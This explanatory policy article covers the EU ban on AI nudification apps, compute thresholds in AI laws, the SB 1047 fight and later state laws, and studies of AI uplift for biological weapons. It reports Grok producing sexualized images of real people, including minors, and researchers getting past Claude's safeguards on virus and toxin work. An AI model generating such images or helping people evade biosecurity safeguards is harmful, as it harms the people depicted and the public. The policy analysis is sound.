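Apps that digitally undress people in photographs had circulated for years, but the original Act only required developers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated images and users to disclose that deepfakes were artificial. Legislators went further after users found, around the turn of 2026, that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. It showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok helped generate millions of sexually explicit images, some of which showed minors.

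Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and X limited its image tool. When the British government threatened action against X in January 2026, Musk accused it of wanting "any excuse for censorship". He was complaining about regulators in general, before the EU had drafted its ban. The regulation's answer to the free-speech objection is that the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented.

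The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus did not include such a ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Council (which represents the member states) and Parliament each added one in March 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped design the ban, told Entrevue that instead of reprimanding platforms, "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it".

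The regulation prohibits a company from selling or offering a system if its purpose is to produce the banned material. It also prohibits this if users can reliably get the system to produce the material without significant technical modification, the developer could have foreseen this, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A ban on the capability itself would have removed most capable image generators from the market, because almost any of them can produce a nude. The regulation prohibits users only from deliberately using a system to produce the banned material.

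Whether a general model is legal thus depends on its safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists refusal training and filters as possible safeguards, which are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. Better safeguards at one company therefore raise the standard for the others. Comparisons of marginal risk lower the standard, because each risky release makes the next one easier to justify.

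Open-weight image models are the hardest case, because the regulation does not specify whether removing their safeguards through further training counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, the developer has not broken the law when a user removes them this way. Under the preamble, any corrective measures must also be reasonable given how the developer released the system, which seems to favour open-weight developers too.

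The ban also leaves out some of the images that provoked it. It covers exposed genitals, buttocks and breasts, and sexually explicit activity, so a humiliating fake picture of a politician in a bikini or lingerie is legal under this provision if it shows none of these. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, argues in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) that victims face a higher bar because they must show that the image identifies them. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher, would require whoever made or shared the image to prove consent.

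The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission said in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. UA.News reports that the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites still accessible that day. One day is too short to judge a law. But 15 months after the deadline for appointing regulators, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies towards better safeguards. It will probably have less effect on small websites hosted abroad.

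### Too broad for industry, too narrow for civil society

Companies complain mainly about the high-risk list, because few of them sell anything that Article 5 bans. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the main requirements, partly because they were unsure what the list covers. In 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems under the draft law. It considered 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. The study predates the final wording of Article 6(3), which probably moved some of these systems off the list but gave companies another vague test to apply.

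Some critics object to the emphasis on regulation itself. Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands, who promotes Dutch start-ups, complained that Europe's ambition "seems to be limited to being good regulators", in an interview cited by NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement*. Tasos Stampelos of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, called the Act "not perfect" but "very much needed".

In 2026, industry won the delay it wanted but only part of the exemption. Parliament had proposed taking all regulated products, including medical devices and toys, largely out of the high-risk rules. No member state supported "such a radical change", according to a paper from the Council of the EU (2026). The final text moved only machinery to its own safety law.

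Civil society groups such as Amnesty International and European Digital Rights say Article 5 bans too little. They wanted a complete ban on facial recognition in public spaces, live or recorded, and a ban on emotion recognition everywhere. They also criticised the weaker rules for police and migration authorities, and the freedom of European companies to export systems that are illegal to use at home. These criticisms are compatible with the complaint that the law burdens harmless products, because the two concern different parts of the law. For example, the law can require costly paperwork for harmless recruitment software and also exempt a border agency from restrictions on a lie detector that may not work.

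### Present harms or future catastrophes

The bans reflect a view about which dangers to address first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called in an open letter for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, partly because they might escape human control. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied that the letter distracted from harms already happening, such as worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted rules that made companies accountable for these harms.

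Their strongest argument is that current harms can be observed, while estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend on theory and indirect tests because nobody has seen one. Researchers can count false matches and find the people whom a fake image has humiliated. In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Gebru and her colleagues also argue that talk of all-powerful AI flatters the companies that build it and draws attention away from their current conduct.

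Supporters of early restrictions reply that a government that waits for victims will act too late if the harm is very large or irreversible. Even a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year. The arithmetic is sound, but critics reject the probability. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised a statement on extinction risk in May 2023, said that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore either kind.

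*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about them but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This counts against the claim that such warnings distract the public. It is weaker evidence about legislators and regulators, who have limited time and budgets and may have to choose between hiring an expert on discrimination and one on biological weapons.

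## Training compute as a legal test of danger

Bans on particular uses, like those in the EU's AI Act, work poorly for general-purpose models, because the same model can help one person write a job application and another write a computer virus. Legislators who wanted to regulate such models needed a way to identify the risky ones, preferably before release. Since 2023 they have mostly used training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

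President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first legal threshold for training compute in October 2023. A company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to notify the US government, report how it protected the weights from theft, and share its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three US states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold.

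| Rule | Compute test | Money test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, or designation by the Commission | None | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
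| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Registration starts on 1 January 2027, safety frameworks and audits a year later |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower but more flexible. As Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number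 of users and the quality of its training data, and it can change the threshold.

### How to calculate training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it has to choose before training begins:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six.

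Meta trained the larger of its first two Llama 3 models, with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Meta trained its later Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU threshold but well below the American one. Parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a model crosses the EU threshold, since the 70-billion-parameter model would also have crossed it if Meta had trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

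Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, a widely used AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 1,000 chips running for a year would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, and about 10,000 would reach the American threshold of 10^26. Real training runs need more chips, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the final training run would cost about $7 million at the EU threshold and $70 million at the American one, not counting staff or experiments.

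### The case for compute as a first filter

Regulators favor compute for practical reasons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four: large collections of chips are detectable, suppliers can deny people access to them, computing is easy to quantify, and few companies make the most advanced chips. Heim and Koessler add that regulators can know how much compute a model will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test its abilities. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model.

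Developers cannot easily evade a compute threshold. They may be able to lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test without making the model less useful, but with a given training method, using less compute generally makes the model worse. The high cost of compute also keeps universities and most small companies below the threshold.

The weakness of this test is that compute measures danger only indirectly. More compute generally makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually brings more abilities, and more abilities usually bring more risk. These correlations are all imperfect. For example, if each were 0.9 and the errors at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If each were 0.7, it would be about 0.34.

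Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute only to select models for a closer look, and to base safeguards on tests of what those models can do. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a pollutant triggers a full risk assessment. On this view, selecting a harmless model does little damage, since the developer can run the tests and drop the precautions.

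### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker points out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. When she wrote, no model in use was known to exceed the American threshold, so the order rested on a prediction about future models. She argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

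Her main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion parameters.

These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws use compute. Falcon trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for the small Llama. The small Llama, the better model, was therefore 22 times smaller but used about a fifth of the compute. That still supports Hooker, but less strongly than the difference in size suggests.

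She also shows that a compute threshold's effect depends heavily on what regulators count. After a model's main training run, developers can use techniques that need little compute but improve the model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A single threshold also treats different types of model unequally, since models that cover many languages need more compute and biological models need far less. Developers could evade the executive order's lower threshold for biological models because it applied only if biological sequences made up most of the training data. The biological model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six, but it did not look clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

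Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which serve as a first filter and so need not measure risk precisely. This answers the complaint about harmless large models well but is less convincing on dangerous small ones, because models below the threshold never undergo the later tests. The EU can still designate such a model, but the American state laws include no equivalent power.

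Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts each year to cover a certain percentage of new models, and would combine compute with other measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends thresholds that adjust over time. Cohere had an interest in the outcome because it develops AI, including multilingual models, and Hooker led its research arm. But if every developer used ten times more compute next year, a threshold based on a percentage would also rise tenfold, and a model that needed scrutiny this year would fall below the threshold without having become any safer.

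### Efficiency, distillation and reasoning at run time

Since 2024, three developments have weakened the link between training compute and ability. The first is more efficient training methods. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over two years.

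DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows the effect. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Wrongly multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold. Hooker had complained that the rules did not specify how to count compute for such models.

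The second development is the spread of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. The compute used to train the more capable model is not counted in the new model's total. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a developer could use a large model to train a nearly as capable one with less than 10^25 FLOP. Fenwick adds that this might not get around the EU's rules, because the Commission can also judge a model by its benchmark results. The Act's preamble also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data.

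The third is reasoning at run time. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10^13 operations for an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 1.4 × 10^16, or 200 times as many. The extra reasoning may make the answer far better, but it doesn't change the model's training compute.

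*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra run-time compute could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as those above it. This effect has limits, and a model of GPT-4's generation could probably not make good use of 100,000 times more run-time compute. If the threshold included run-time compute, whether a model crossed it would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer could not know in advance.

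*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much compute as the original training. Heim and Koessler had used similar figures to argue that regulators should count only the original run. That advice is now outdated because developers use much more extensive further training to teach models to reason. xAI says it used about as much compute on this stage for Grok 4 in 2025 as on the original training. The New York and Illinois laws count compute from both stages.

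Defenders of compute thresholds could long argue that the best language models were also those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this argument and concludes that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the largest models. The pattern has since had at least one notable exception. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it outperformed.

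Leading developers still spend heavily on computing, so compute remains a fairly good way to identify the companies that deserve attention, though it is less reliable for identifying their most dangerous models. The number of models above the thresholds is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, 81 of them above 10^26.

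Regulators therefore have reasons to move the thresholds in both directions. Better training methods are a reason to lower them, since the same abilities now take less compute. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise them, since more small developers will otherwise have to comply. Any evidence that models above the thresholds are harmless would also support raising them.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, attached much heavier duties to the compute threshold than Biden's order had. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut each model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them, including for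 damages after a disaster.

Start-ups and their investors, among them Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, argued that the bill would burden new companies and drive them out of California. Wiener replied that hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training one model. He had added the $100 million minimum in June 2024 to reassure them. The original bill had also covered any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, however little compute it used, and start-ups feared that this would eventually include them. Removing that provision met their objection, but it also removed the bill's main way of covering models that reached the same capability with less compute.

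Open-source developers had a stronger complaint, which was that nobody can shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and the original developer might be held responsible for how those people used them. The sponsors amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control. They also shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. But removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have been responsible in the case that worried open-source developers most.

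The bill's supporters thought this was right. In their view, a careful developer would not publish a model's weights if anyone could cheaply turn the model into a weapon. The two sides disagreed about whether publishing the weights of a very capable model can ever count as reasonable care, and amending the threshold could not settle that question.

Meta, the largest American developer of open-weight models, said that the bill would deter such releases and relied on safety standards that did not exist. Llama 3.1 had used less than half the compute needed for the bill to apply, but a successor might well have crossed the threshold. Some academics also opposed the bill, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, who argued that universities would suffer if companies stopped releasing models for them to study. The sponsors could answer that no university would have to comply, but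 this did not address her concern about access. Li had an interest of her own, because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

The companies most likely to fall under the bill disagreed about it. OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then concluded in August 2024 that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. This split makes it hard to see the bill as an attack on the whole industry, although a company that sells access through its own servers could comply more easily than one that gives away its model weights.

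Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

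Newsom's argument about small models is a sound criticism of compute thresholds, but it is a better reason to add dangerous small models to the law than to leave all models out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that rules about use come too late once developers have built a dangerous system, because nobody can enforce them on every user. Wiener, quoted in Legal Dive, said the veto left developers of a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

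### Disclosure laws with a revenue test

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The new law omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and liability for disasters, and mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk. That fits Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light duties to a crude measure. Li had meanwhile helped lead the expert group whose report influenced the law.

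SB 53 also replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test. A developer that crosses the compute threshold must publish basic information about its model and report serious safety incidents. Only developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford to comply, but it has little to do with danger. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without having to publish a framework.

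New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, instead covered companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. According to JD Supra, it exempted universities doing academic research but covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

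The amendments brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how they introduced the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the separate test for distilled models, which made the law easier to apply but reopened a loophole that the original had closed. The amended bill (New York State Senate, 2026) counts the compute a developer uses to change an existing model, but does not mention the compute that went into a different model whose answers the developer used.

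The amended law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers may disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". They therefore cannot dismiss the danger of information because a rival's chatbot also provides it. This prevents the baseline for information from rising steadily, as it can when developers compare their models with competitors' models.

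Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer pays for the audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and met the law's other requirements, but not whether the model is safe. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass.

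The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

### Meta's refusal to sign the EU code of practice

The AI Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk only in general terms. The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, but one that does not sign must show this some other way.

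Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. He predicted that it would slow the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them. He also cited the European companies that had asked that month for a pause in the Act.

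Kaplan did not specify which measures went too far, so his main claim is hard to check. But Meta had more at stake than most competitors because it published its weights. The Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so a model like Llama 3.1 loses that exemption when its training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP. Safety measures that depend on monitoring customers are also much harder to apply to a model that runs on other people's computers.

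Google had similar doubts, warning that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, but it signed anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, which also publishes open-weight models, signed too, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the Act. The Commission said that companies that did not sign the code would have to explain how they complied and could expect more requests for information.

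## Whether AI makes biological weapons easier to build

Nearly every law and safety framework for advanced AI addresses biological weapons, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. There is little direct evidence that AI has made such attacks easier. In 2025, Indian police investigated an alleged plot whose members had asked chatbots about a poison, but according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, it is unclear whether the answers helped them. Assessors have therefore relied on written tests, planning exercises and laboratory work with harmless materials.

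The dispute concerns two technologies, language models and biological design tools. Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT explain methods, suggest plans and help users work out why an experiment failed. Biological design tools learn from genetic or protein data instead of ordinary text, and they predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that language models could bring existing weapons within reach of more people, while design tools could let skilled people cause greater damage. In the formula for expected harm, a language model would mainly raise the number of attempts and their chance of success, and a design tool would mainly raise the harm per success.

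People who worry most about language models point out that few people are trained to work with dangerous viruses. A tool that made up for missing training would greatly enlarge the group of possible attackers, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their thresholds for known biological weapons with untrained people in mind. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, describes a different danger, that AI could help scientists make known pathogens more dangerous by amplifying their expertise instead of replacing it. Digi24 reports that experts see this use of AI by well-equipped organisations as the more immediate risk, and the design of entirely new pathogens as a longer-term one.

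The misuse Anthropic has disclosed fits Lentzos's view better. In September 2026 the company reported five cases in which researchers outside the United States had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some found ways around the safeguards after Claude blocked their first requests. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, and Anthropic sees only its own users, so the five cases are weak evidence about which group is more dangerous.

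### Early tests of plans and knowledge

In January 2024, the research institute RAND published one of the first experiments on this question in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of experts played terrorists planning a biological attack. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use a language model. Access to a model made no measurable difference to the risk.

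A week later, OpenAI reported a larger study in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 and the internet and the other half only the internet. Graders scored their written answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

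Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that neither study was conclusive. RAND's study had only 15 groups of three people, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Both studies graded text and did not test whether anyone could have carried out the work. Both also used models that developers soon replaced.

The Virology Capabilities Test made the danger look greater. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, published it with other organisations in April 2025. The test asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, and an answer counts as correct only if it identifies every true statement on a list. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

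This result shows that a model can know more about laboratory problems than many specialists, but not that a person with the model could do the work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, which is only part of the ability to misuse biology. Beam's developers also left out 172 of the test's 279 questions because those require images, so their scores are not comparable with scores on the full test.

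### The laboratory trial of 2025

To find out whether such knowledge helps beginners in practice, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

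Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

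Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The study's planners and a separate group of forecasters had expected much higher success rates and a large benefit from AI.

| Share completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

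Other results favored the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

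Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have hindered participants modestly or helped them substantially, but a fivefold increase in success looks unlikely for these models and users. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%.

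Unlike an attacker, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. A benefit measured on these tasks therefore doesn't imply an equal increase in the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, human-caused outbreaks would become only twice as likely.

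### Why high test scores did not produce successful experiments

A model can answer a virologist's question correctly and still be of little use to a beginner, who doesn't know what to ask and struggles to recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can help interpret pictures of experiments. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

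Good advice can have a limited effect when other obstacles remain. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of beginners can work out the right procedure and 15% of those can carry it out, so 6% succeed. If a model raises the first figure to 60%, the success rate rises to only 9%, a difference that would usually go undetected in a trial with 153 participants. Even perfect advice would raise the success rate to no more than 15%.

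In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer difficult biology questions and do other tasks on a computer, with no laboratory work. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on most of the tests that experts had also taken. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. This supports the idea that part of the gap between test scores and laboratory results comes from how novices use models.

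The models' own mistakes also contributed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They studied one task in which participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting manual work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

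But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29, or 41%, succeeded at the manual part. This rate may overstate how well beginners in general would do, since those who chose correctly may also have been the most able. It still suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill.

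This matters for newer models because developers can correct bad advice much more easily than they can give a user practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions than the mid-2025 models did. The researchers expect future trials to find greater uplift, but only another trial could confirm this.

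Researchers also disagree about how hard manual skills are to learn. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even state weapons programmes struggled because much of the necessary knowledge came only from experience and teamwork. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but argue that beginners can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, citing the many students and amateurs who have done so. However, an attacker working alone would not have the teachers that most students have.

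The trial partly supports each side. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected, but almost everyone failed to complete the whole core sequence. That failure rate is less reassuring if an attack would require only the easier skills.

A trial with mid-2025 models cannot show what later ones can do, especially if users have become better at working with them or can connect them to automated equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They published it six months after the trial ended, and developers had released stronger models by then. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs one of the trial's senior authors, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though it thinks future trials could be faster. Nobody appears to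 have published a comparable trial with 2026 models yet.

### Precautionary safeguards

AI developers have had to decide on safeguards before such evidence was available. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, a stricter set of measures for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The company said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could help that much. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures.

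Anthropic's evidence suggested danger but did not prove it. In its own small trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. Anthropic's framework required stricter protections unless the company could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so inconclusive evidence was enough to require them.

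Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. It also offered rewards for finding jailbreaks and introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave its systems. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need longer to copy them and would be easier to catch.

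OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for users. It treated the system as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached this level, but activated the safeguards as a precaution.

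Such caution is reasonable when safeguards impose little burden and a mistake could be irreversible. Its weakness is that as models improve, they master the tests that developers once used to show a model was safe, so restrictions may result from a shortage of difficult tests as well as from evidence of danger. Active Site's trial, which included Claude Opus 4, later found no significant uplift in the laboratory. This gave critics some support, but the results were consistent with a wide range of effects, so they did not show that Anthropic had been wrong to act.

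### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's current framework distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological danger. They differ in both the likely user and the weapon:

- CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 is the ability to significantly help more capable groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, to make and use novel weapons whose damage could far exceed that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

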